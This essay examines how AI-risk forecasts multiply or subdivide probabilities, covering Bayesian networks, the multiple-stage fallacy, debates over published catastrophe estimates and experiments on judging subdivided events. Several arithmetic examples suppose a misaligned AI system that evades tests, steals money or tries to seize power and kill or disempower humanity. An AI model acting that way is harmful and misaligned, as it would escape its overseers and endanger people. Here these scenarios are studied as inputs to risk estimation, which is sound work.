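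The shared causes raise the estimate considerably. Multiplying the network's marginal probabilities for the motive, opportunity, means, construction and incentive, as if the five events were independent, would give about 0.5%. This is a third of the correct figure, mainly because it repeatedly counts the chance that there is no workable design. One dependence lowers the estimate. The probability of an incentive is 66% overall but 40.5% when the AGI is dangerous in all three ways, because some users would see the danger and not want it.

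Leaving an arrow out of a network can affect the result as much as including one. Pilditch's network has no arrow between hardware and design, so it treats them as independent and multiplies 65% by 65% to get a 42% probability of having both. He based both figures on earlier forecasts, including Carlsmith's. But Carlsmith's 65% was the probability that building advanced systems would be both possible and affordable, which already requires the hardware and the design. If the probability of having both is 65%, the network's result rises from 1.6% to 2.4%.

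The chain rule doesn't require each event to have a single cause, but Pilditch argues that a simple chain assumes this and so leaves out important structure. In one of his examples, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is, which gives 24%. He then adds a second cause, the incentive to build it. There is a 60% chance of an incentive, and a feasible AGI has a 90% chance of being built with one and 5% without. The answer falls to 17%, and he says the original 24% was too high because it left out the incentive.

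The new numbers, however, imply a 56% chance that AGI is built if it is feasible, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Someone who believed them should have answered 56% instead of 80%, and a chain that used 56% would also give 17%. Adding the incentive may help people notice that 80% is too high, which is a good reason to draw the network, but it doesn't show that the chain was the wrong way to combine the probabilities.

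### The cost of filling in the tables

A node with yes-or-no outcomes needs one probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes, so each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of probabilities. One parent requires two, five require 32, and ten require 1,024.

Pilditch's network needs 73 probabilities, compared with six for Carlsmith's chain. The missing arrows keep that number down by assuming that some events don't directly affect others. Without those assumptions, describing the network's 11 yes-or-no events would take 2,047 probabilities. Of the 73, 43 are zero as a matter of logic. For example, an AGI that nobody builds can't cause a catastrophe. That leaves 30 to estimate.

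More than half of the 30 numbers describe the incentive, which has four parents. One of these numbers is the probability that people would want an AGI if they knew it was misaligned and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but could still control it. Pilditch chose 60% and described his numbers for such cases as speculative. Nobody has a record of similar decisions to consult, and an expert who has to answer dozens of questions like this may give each one little thought. Jackson and colleagues say the two main limits on large networks are the difficulty of supplying these numbers and the amount of computation required.

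The extra work is easier to justify when researchers can measure some of the nodes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes networks that link an AI system's scores on hacking tests to its effect on each stage of a cyberattack, so the estimate of the damage changes when a new system scores higher. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous one. These estimates are enough only if the earlier stages provide no further information. If successful attackers tend to be more skilled, each success is more evidence of skill, so attackers' skill should be a parent of every stage.

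*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that Bayesian networks suit unprecedented risks because they don't require a history of catastrophes. They can combine measurements with expert judgment and represent each input as a range. But if nobody has data for a node, its probabilities are still only someone's opinion, and replacing a single number with a range doesn't add any evidence.

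Drawing values from those ranges independently can also bring back the problem with Bates's simulation. A network represents causes that events share in the world, but an expert's estimates can also be linked, because someone who is too pessimistic in one table is probably too pessimistic in the others. If a simulation draws each entry from a different expert, it loses these links and can make the mean risk too low. Modelers can avoid this by using one expert's complete set of tables in each run and then averaging the results across experts.

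## Splitting a forecast into more steps

In principle, the number of steps in a forecast doesn't matter, because the chain rule gives the same answer however finely the forecaster divides the events. But smaller steps need higher probabilities, and people often don't raise their numbers enough. A long chain can then make almost anything look unlikely, including events that later happen.

### Trump's six stages

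In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. The explanatory page *Multiple stage fallacy* names them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

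By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of passing both, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance at about 75%.

This doesn't prove that Silver's last two numbers were wrong in August. By March, bettors knew how Trump had passed the earlier stages, including how many votes he had won and which rivals had dropped out. Silver had to average over every way Trump might get that far, including narrow escapes. Still, 25% looks low for a candidate who has already survived four stages that were expected to stop him.

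Correcting only the last two stages would also have left the forecast too low. Four stages at 50% each and a 75% chance of passing both of the other two give 4.7%. Silver later thought that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, according to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). Even with the last two stages corrected, he would have needed an average of about 60% to 67% for the first four to reach that range.

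Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver thought the main problem might have been the lack of a statistical model, which left him relying on educated guesses, rather than the multiplication. He also said that history made Trump an underdog, but that there were too few past nominations to justify so low a number. He warned against learning too much from a single surprise. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone can't show that the forecast was bad.

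### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He also criticized an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and answers it point by point. The quoted diagnosis identifies three problems.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Silver hadn't conditioned each step's probability enough on the earlier steps having happened. Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had just won a series of contests. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know to condition on earlier steps don't do it fully, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than seeing it happen.

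Another problem was that forecasters ignored alternative paths. If there is more than one way to reach a stage, some of the listed events don't need to happen. Yudkowsky did not at first think this had mattered much for Silver's forecast, but *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky also complained that people tend to give middling probabilities, and he thought that those who had read about overconfidence were especially prone to this. If nobody wants to give any step more than 80%, anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps, and someone who already doubts the event will be tempted to list more. The market price in March implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would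 then win at the convention, but both estimates might have sounded reckless without the market to support them.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this style of reasoning. His three complaints don't support so broad a conclusion, because the chain rule itself is valid and a careful forecaster could avoid each mistake he describes. A commenter on his essay objected that the name blurs the difference between dividing an event into stages and doing it badly.

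### Kaufman's frozen body and the sales funnel

Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. His first chain had about 30 probabilities, and Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every estimate on the earlier steps going well. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only cases in which society had not collapsed first. When estimating the later steps, he had also tried to imagine a world where the earlier ones had succeeded. He gave only a small chance that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a world able to scan the brain would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he agreed that imagining such a world is hard, and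 he saw this difficulty as a reason to trust such forecasts less.

He had also looked for alternatives, such as doctors reviving the frozen body directly, but he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are toxic. He admitted one error of the kind Yudkowsky described. His first version had so many catch-all categories for "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failing for a reason he hadn't listed. He cut these down in a later version. As for motive, he had wanted cryonics to work, and he had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

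One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay still thought Kaufman hadn't adjusted the later probabilities enough for the success of the earlier steps. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later failures less likely. This adjustment is so hard to work out for 30 events that Kaufman could hardly have done it for all of them.

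Kaufman's broader defense was that companies use the same method to predict sales. A shop might find that 20% of visitors to its website look at a product, 20% of those put it in their basket, and 25% of those pay for it. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, so 10,000 visitors should lead to 100 sales. Kaufman wrote that such estimates work fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate.

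The sales funnel avoids the problem that worried Yudkowsky because the shop can measure its conditional probabilities. It measures the last rate among people who have already put the product in their basket, so keen buyers are already overrepresented. Nobody can observe a group of worlds that have passed the first four steps toward an AI catastrophe. The funnel therefore shows only that multiplying works when the conditional probabilities are good, which was never in doubt. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project often used the method. This is more relevant because they had to judge their probabilities instead of measuring them, but it rests on one person's memory.

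### How small errors build up

Suppose a step has a true probability of 0.4 and a forecaster splits it into four smaller steps. Their conditional probabilities must multiply to 0.4, so their geometric mean has to be the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.795. If the forecaster finds that a little high and says 0.7 each time, the product is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

Each answer is only 12% too low, but the result is 40% too low. In general, if every answer is *r* times what it should be, the product of *n* answers is *rⁿ* times what it should be.

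The table splits the same event into more and more steps. The third column shows the result if each answer is 5 percentage points too low, and the last column shows the result if the forecaster always answers 0.7.

| Number of parts | Average needed for 0.4 | Product if each answer is 0.05 too low | Product if every answer is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
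| 4 | 0.795 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.892 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.944 | 0.17 | 0.003 |

The last column shows how much giving the same reasonable-sounding answer at every step can change a forecast. As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out, moderate probabilities make an argument look convincing even when their product is a massive underestimate. But middling answers can also push a forecast up. With one or two steps, answering 0.7 for each gives a result that is too high. If three steps each have a true probability of 0.1, a forecaster who says 0.2 for each will get a product eight times the true value.

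Splitting can also improve a forecast, because smaller questions may be easier to answer. Suppose someone who estimates the whole step is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, up or down, but can estimate each of the four parts to within a factor of 1.2. If the four errors are independent, some will cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the typical size of a sum of four independent errors is twice the size of one, since the square root of four is two. The product is therefore typically wrong by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44, slightly better than 1.5. If all four errors go the same way, nothing cancels and the factor is 1.2⁴, or 2.07. Splitting helped in one case and hurt in the other, although the individual answers were equally good. Someone who is too optimistic about AI in general is likely to make errors that go the same way. (The next section covers experiments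 on how people's estimates change when they see an event divided.)

### Repeated steps and optional steps

Some chains go wrong because of what is on the list, even if nobody shades a number.

Adding a step to a forecast can lead analysts to count the same failure twice. Suppose they give a 50% chance that a company's tests miss a dangerous flaw in an AI system. They then add a step in which the company releases the system without knowing about the flaw, and give that 50% as well, because tests often reveal such flaws. But they already counted the chance that the tests work in the first step. If the tests are the only way to find the flaw and the company will certainly release any system that passes them, the second probability should be 100%, which makes the product 50% rather than 25%.

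A step can also be helpful without being necessary. Suppose an AI system that tries to seize power has a 50% chance of stealing a large sum of money first. It then has a 60% chance of success with the money and a 40% chance without it. A chain that lists the theft as a step gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The true chance of success is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%.

Conditioning each probability more carefully on the earlier steps fixes the repeated step, because a careful analyst would notice that the second probability should be 100%. It can't fix the optional step, so the analysts have to remove that step or add a branch in which the theft doesn't happen.

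### Ten events before 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten events. They defined transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated each probability assuming that the earlier events had happened.

| Event by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
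|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
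| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They acknowledged that a framework with ten factors is almost bound to produce low odds, so they checked whether they had left out alternatives or conditioned their estimates too weakly on earlier steps. They argued that their events were general enough to cover most routes to AGI. They also said they had changed several numbers to fit a world on its way to AGI, for example by assuming that chip factories would be built faster and that the risk of war would be greater.

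Even so, having so many steps makes a high final probability hard to reach. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, and that mean would have to be 93% for the final probability to reach 50%.

The state of AI in late 2026 is most relevant to the first three events. AI agents now complete long software projects and prove new mathematical theorems, so 60% looks much too low as the probability of inventing the algorithms. Developers can train a model in a new skill within months and then give every copy that skill at once, which no human profession can do. For many routine computer tasks, AI already does an hour's worth of human work for far less than $25. None of the three events has fully happened, because the definition covers nearly all valuable tasks and today's systems can't do many of the physical ones. Robots have further to go, since they work in trials and on some production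 lines but nobody yet makes cheap general-purpose ones in large numbers. Construction of data centers and power supplies has grown very fast, though the fifth event requires much more.

Setting the first three events to 100% would raise the forecast from 0.4% to 10.4%, but it should rise further because the same progress would make later events more likely. AI systems that were cheap, quick to learn and as capable as people could help design robots and chip factories. If AGI arrived early, there would also be less time for anything to derail it.

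The original numbers give a 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment over about 20 years. If that risk is spread evenly over time and the technical events all come together in late 2033, only seven more years of risk remain, and the chance of getting through them is 71%. Someone who gave the five technical events probabilities of 95%, 95%, 80%, 80% and 80% on this schedule would get

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 33%.

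These inputs are only illustrative, but they give an answer about 80 times the original. The speed of AI progress affects nearly every event on the list, so a forecaster who misjudged it in 2023 would have misjudged the probabilities of many events in the same direction.

The forecast's deadline is 17 years away, and no system may meet its definition of transformative AGI by then. But even if transformative AGI is unlikely, the risk of an AI catastrophe could be higher than the probability of transformative AGI. Replacing nearly all human labor requires cheap robots, but the kind of system Carlsmith's argument is about, one that can hack, do research and persuade people to act for it, may not need them.

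### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, replied in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* with five ways the catastrophe might be avoided. He estimated the chance that each would work if all the earlier ones had failed.

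| What prevents the catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance that everything so far fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find other ways to align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

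Adelstein used the result to argue against near certainty. He pointed out that even someone who gave each safeguard only a 10% chance of working would put the risk at 59%. But he also called a 2.6% risk insane and urged people to work on alignment.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he had not committed it, because he had conditioned each probability on the earlier safeguards failing. He thought Silver's case was different, since a candidate who has passed several stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas an AI system that is misaligned and has given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone. He also noted that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument has many uncertain steps.

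Max Harms, an alignment researcher and colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying "conditional on" isn't enough. He objected to Adelstein's remark that taking "the outside view" on each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. An outside view is an estimate based on general experience instead of the details of the case. Harms imagined someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and, knowing nothing about any particular year, answers 99% every time. Those answers imply only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years, so this person would arrive at a 63% chance of doom merely by dividing the century into years.

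In a similar example, Adelstein's essay observes that someone who finds the five steps too hard to judge and assigns 50% to each would get 3.1%. This is close to his own estimate of 2.6% but doesn't support it, because the same person would get 12.5% with three steps and 0.1% with ten, without knowing anything more about AI.

Harms's most specific objection is that Adelstein counts the benefits of training twice. Adelstein's second safeguard is ordinary training, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward the answers that people rate more highly. His reasons for hope about the third safeguard include using reinforcement learning to direct the AI's drives and training it in many environments, but the third safeguard matters only if ordinary training has already failed. Harms suggested combining the second and third safeguards into one step with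 a 91% chance of success.

Merging the two steps into one with a 91% chance of success would leave the total at 2.6%, because the chance of failure would still be 9% (30% times 30%). Merging helps only if it leads someone to choose a different number. If Adelstein had given 80% to a single question about whether alignment succeeds, his total would have been 5.8%. If the third safeguard added nothing, it would have been 8.6%. Double counting could have lowered his answer by a factor of up to 3.3, which is a serious error, but correcting it would still leave the total far below certainty.

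A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, another copy of Harms's reply, argued that Adelstein had used human feedback as shorthand for all current alignment methods. Harms accepted that he had probably read the term too narrowly. The broader reading makes the 70% estimate for the second safeguard easier to defend, because it includes better methods. But it also makes the double counting worse, because if more methods have failed by the second step, fewer remain that could succeed at the third.

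Harms also thought a 60% chance of shutting AI down after a near miss was far too high. He split it into five steps: the AI does something frightening, people notice, they unite to stop it, they win, and they keep the technology banned. He used Adelstein's own arithmetic to show that five steps at 80% each have only a one in three chance of all happening, which would raise the total to 4.4%. But this treats the steps as independent, a weakness Harms complains about elsewhere. A world that has united against a frightening AI is more likely than most to win and to keep a ban in place. The five steps need to average only 90% to justify Adelstein's 60%.

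A commenter objected that a long list should favor safety, because doom requires many things to happen and safety requires only one. This is true of Adelstein's five safeguards, but it doesn't justify the shutdown step, since a single safeguard can itself depend on several things going right.

Adelstein's chain also leaves out some catastrophes. Harms mentions people misusing an obedient AI, a single dangerous system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence. Adelstein separately estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from other uses of AI at about 8%. Adding this to the 2.6% gives at most 10.6%, so quoting 2.6% as his total estimate of AI risk leaves out most of it.

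Adelstein's numbers are conditional, so he didn't treat the steps as independent, as another commenter assumed, but he could be too optimistic about all five. Allowing for that means averaging the totals from whole chains, as with the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. If he gave a 90% chance to his own view and a 10% chance to one in which every safeguard has only a 10% chance of working, his total would be 0.9 × 2.6% + 0.1 × 59%, or 8.2%. Adelstein recognized that a small chance of a much higher risk can raise an estimate more than a larger chance of zero risk lowers it. In his example, someone who starts at 1%, then gives a 2% chance to the view that the risk is 30% and an 8% chance to the view that it is zero, should end up at 1.5%.

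Harms would replace the five steps with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might still turn out fine. He thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that people build it, is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's numbers imply 2.9% in that case. In *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), a two-hour debate with Adelstein, the host of Doom Debates challenged the chain on similar grounds. But most of the gap between the two sides comes from a disagreement about whether current training methods work, and changing the number of steps wouldn't resolve it.

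### SaferAI's rules for splitting

The organization SaferAI builds risk models for cases such as criminals using AI to carry out cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* how they decide where to divide an attack into steps. Smaller steps are often easier to estimate. They also show which defenses matter most, and researchers can match each step to tests of particular AI abilities.

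Experts often know how a broad step usually turns out without knowing every way it can happen. For example, they can draw on a record of past successes to estimate whether a government's hackers will get into a network. Once analysts divide that question into particular methods of entry, they will miss some methods that the broad answer would have included. Experts may also imagine different methods when they answer the smaller questions, so the combined estimates don't describe any single possible attack.

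Murray and colleagues use five rules to balance these concerns. Each bears on one or more of the errors above.

| Rule | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Split until an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover all the ways AI could affect the attack | Middling answers to questions too broad to judge |
| Avoid steps whose different outcomes would lead to different attack paths | Weak conditioning, when a later probability depends on how an earlier step turned out |
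| Leave out steps that are helpful but not necessary | Ignored alternatives, like success without the stolen money |
| Leave out steps that can fail only in ways an earlier step has already covered | Double counting, as with the two alignment steps |
| Don't split a step if choosing the parts adds more error than a broad estimate would | Missing alternatives and the build-up of small errors |

The last rule applies most often when analysts have data on how a step turns out but not on how it happens. It limits the first rule, since analysts who followed only that one would tend to keep splitting. By this standard, Silver might have done better to start with how often similar candidates had won past nominations, although he had few cases to use.

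Even with these rules, an expert may be unwilling to say 95% when 95% is right. To improve the numbers themselves, Murray and colleagues ask for probabilities conditional on the success of earlier steps, keep the same experts for a whole model, and have experienced forecasters question the experts' reasoning. In one check, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a badly wrong number in a familiar field. It is weaker evidence that an expert would notice small errors in the same direction, which can add up to a large error over a long chain.

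Their models also leave out some dependencies. For example, more criminals will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to work, but the models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Suppose a year is equally likely to have 100 attempts with a 10% chance of success each, or 300 attempts with a 30% chance each. These would produce 10 and 90 successful attacks on average, so the expected number is 50. Multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average chance of success (20%) gives only 40.

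## Experiments on how subdividing an event changes its estimate

Psychologists have found in experiments since the 1970s that dividing an event into parts often changes people's estimates of its probability, even though the event itself stays the same and the estimates should too. Listing more of the ways a failure can happen tends to raise the estimate. Adding required steps to a sequence tends to lower it, since people who judge the steps separately and multiply tend to get a lower number than people who judge the whole sequence at once.

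### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches. Some students saw a version missing three of the six main branches. All the students received a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

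If the students had noticed that branches were missing, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The table uses the results the same researchers reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Cause of the delay | Full diagram (93 people) | First shortened diagram (29 people) | Second shortened diagram (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
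| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if nothing were lost | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The branches missing from the first shortened diagram together held 39 percentage points in the full diagram. Only about 6 of those points moved to "all other problems", and the rest went to the branches still shown. With the second shortened diagram, 15 of the 53 missing points moved to "all other problems".

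The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 16 mechanics who saw the first shortened diagram gave 21.5% to "all other problems". Based on the answers of 13 others who saw the full diagram, they should have given it 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the removed branches' share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%, but the mechanics still missed more than half of it.

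In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a starting failure was less likely overall. This effect on the overall estimate matters more for forecasts of AI catastrophe than how people divide probability among the branches, because nobody can list every way that AI might cause a catastrophe. A reader who sees a tree with four pathways will probably give too little weight to a fifth that it omits.

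Part of the effect may be harmless. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, attributed it partly to causes that don't come to mind and partly to ambiguous categories. Someone who can't find a branch for the starting system might reasonably count a loose cable as a battery problem. The experiment also didn't test whose answers were closest to the truth, which would have required repair records. The full diagram might have led people to give too much weight to rare problems.

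Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two, although the two halves together covered the same problems as the original branch.

### Parts that add up to more than the whole

To explain results like these, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" are the same event, but the longer description usually gets a higher probability. It may remind people of accidents they had forgotten, or make the ones they remember seem more important.

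Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the formula. Let *s*(A) be the support for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the person's probability for A is

P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Suppose a detective has five suspects for a murder, one of whom must be guilty, and the evidence gives each a support of 1. The detective judges the probability that the first suspect is guilty rather than "someone else". If the detective considers the other four individually, "someone else" has a support of 4, and the first suspect's probability is 1/5, or 20%. But people tend to discount possibilities that they lump together. If "someone else" gets a support of only 2.4, the first suspect's probability is 1/3.4, or 29%. Judging all five suspects this way gives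 probabilities that add up to 147%. With only two suspects, "someone else" is one particular person, so nothing is lumped together and the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment with a similar five-suspect murder. When people read stronger evidence against every suspect, their estimates added up to an even higher total. The same could happen to someone who reads a persuasive book about each of five AI disasters, only one of which can occur.

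Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same choices plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diseases and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

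In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The four outcomes don't overlap, and together they cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. All four average estimates were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, which makes this better evidence of error than the car experiment.

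To check whether the physicians had taken the question as a hint that the outcome was likely, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half judged the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If a question made its own outcome seem likelier, this total should also have been well over 100%.

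A longer description of an event can sometimes lower its estimated probability. In experiments by the psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his coauthors, people judged a category as a whole less likely when its description named unusual examples. "Death from an AI-designed virus or any other AI disaster" might get a higher estimate than "death from an AI disaster", while a version that named something far-fetched might get a lower one.

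### Drifting toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start by giving every category on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The estimates therefore depend on how the analyst divided the possibilities.

The wording of a question can by itself suggest how to divide the possibilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work, uses the example of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, "hotter" and "not hotter", may start from an estimate of 1/2, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other days may start from 1/7.

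A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person's considered probability for an event is *p*, the list has *n* categories, and the event takes up *k* of them. If the person gives a weight of λ to equal shares, the answer is

λ × *k*/*n* + (1 − λ) × *p*.

Suppose someone would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4% after careful thought, and gives a weight of only 0.1 to dividing the probability equally among the listed possibilities.

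| Categories on the questionnaire | Equal share for catastrophe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophe, four good outcomes | 20% | 5.6% |
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% | 8.6% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, one good outcome | 80% | 11.6% |

A questionnaire's writer can double the estimate by subdividing the event, without providing any information about AI. The effect is proportionally largest for events that people think are unlikely, because even a small shift toward giving each listed option an equal probability is then large compared with *p*.

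Equal shares could also explain the answers about the heart patient. Each physician in effect judged one outcome against "anything else", so all four groups would have started from 50%, for a total of 200%. A weight of 0.64 on that starting point would give 0.64 × 200% + 0.36 × 100% = 164%. With only two outcomes, the starting points add up to 100%, so the total is 100% whatever the weight. Support theory predicts the same pattern, so we can't tell from these answers which explanation is right.

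### Why causes and steps push in opposite directions

Applying the formula to both kinds of division shows how one habit can raise some forecasts and lower others. Suppose an event has a true probability of 40%, and a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions about its parts, giving a weight of 0.1 to the equal share of 50%. The forecaster adds the answers if the parts are equally likely causes that can't occur together, and multiplies them if the parts are equally likely steps that must all happen.

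| Number of parts | Sum when the parts are causes | Product when the parts are steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 38% |
| 4 | 56% | 34% |
| 8 | 76% | 28% |

With eight causes, each has a true probability of 5%, and the forecaster says 9.5%. With eight steps, each has a true conditional probability of 89%, and the forecaster says 85%. All the answers move toward 50%, so the forecaster overestimates the causes and underestimates the steps.

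Pulling estimates toward 50% makes the product too low when the steps are likely and too high when they are unlikely. Most of Carlsmith's premises have probabilities above 50%, so this pull would probably have lowered his total, although it would have raised his 40% answers slightly.

Whether subdividing raises or lowers the estimate also depends on what the analyst lists. Adelstein lists five safeguards, all of which must fail for catastrophe to occur. Even without new information, adding a sixth safeguard with a middling chance of working will lower the estimated risk, while adding a sixth way for AI to kill everyone will probably raise it.

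### Judging a sequence as a whole

People also tend to give too high a number when they estimate the probability of a long sequence directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of its steps. In Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, people chose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged a series by the probabilities of the individual events. They overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

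If seven independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all seven happen is 48%, which is worse than a coin toss. Someone who starts from 90% and adjusts down too little will prefer to bet on all seven events happening over the coin toss.

Experts also give inconsistent estimates. In *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022), 78% of 215 physicians gave a two-step sequence a probability that was too high given their own estimates of the steps. The research was prompted by a case in which doctors gave parents misleading advice about the odds and the child died from injuries during a prolonged labor.

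A group of 67 obstetricians read about a baby whose brow was coming first during labor. They estimated the probability that the baby would turn to a better position and the mother would then deliver vaginally. Afterwards they estimated the probability of the turn, and the probability of a vaginal delivery if the baby had turned. By the chain rule, the product of these two answers should equal the overall estimate. On average, the overall estimate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the product. The gap was 19.8 points for 84 lung specialists, who estimated the probability that a patient had cancer and a biopsy would find it. Of those specialists, 19 thought the two events together were more likely than either one alone.

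Arkes and colleagues then tried to correct the error by asking 64 other obstetricians about the two steps first. This made no clear difference. Their overall estimates were still 18 points above the product of the two steps, and 70% of them gave an overall estimate inconsistent with their own steps, compared with 75% in the original group. A forecaster who wants the benefit of a chain therefore has to multiply the steps' probabilities, not just think about the steps.

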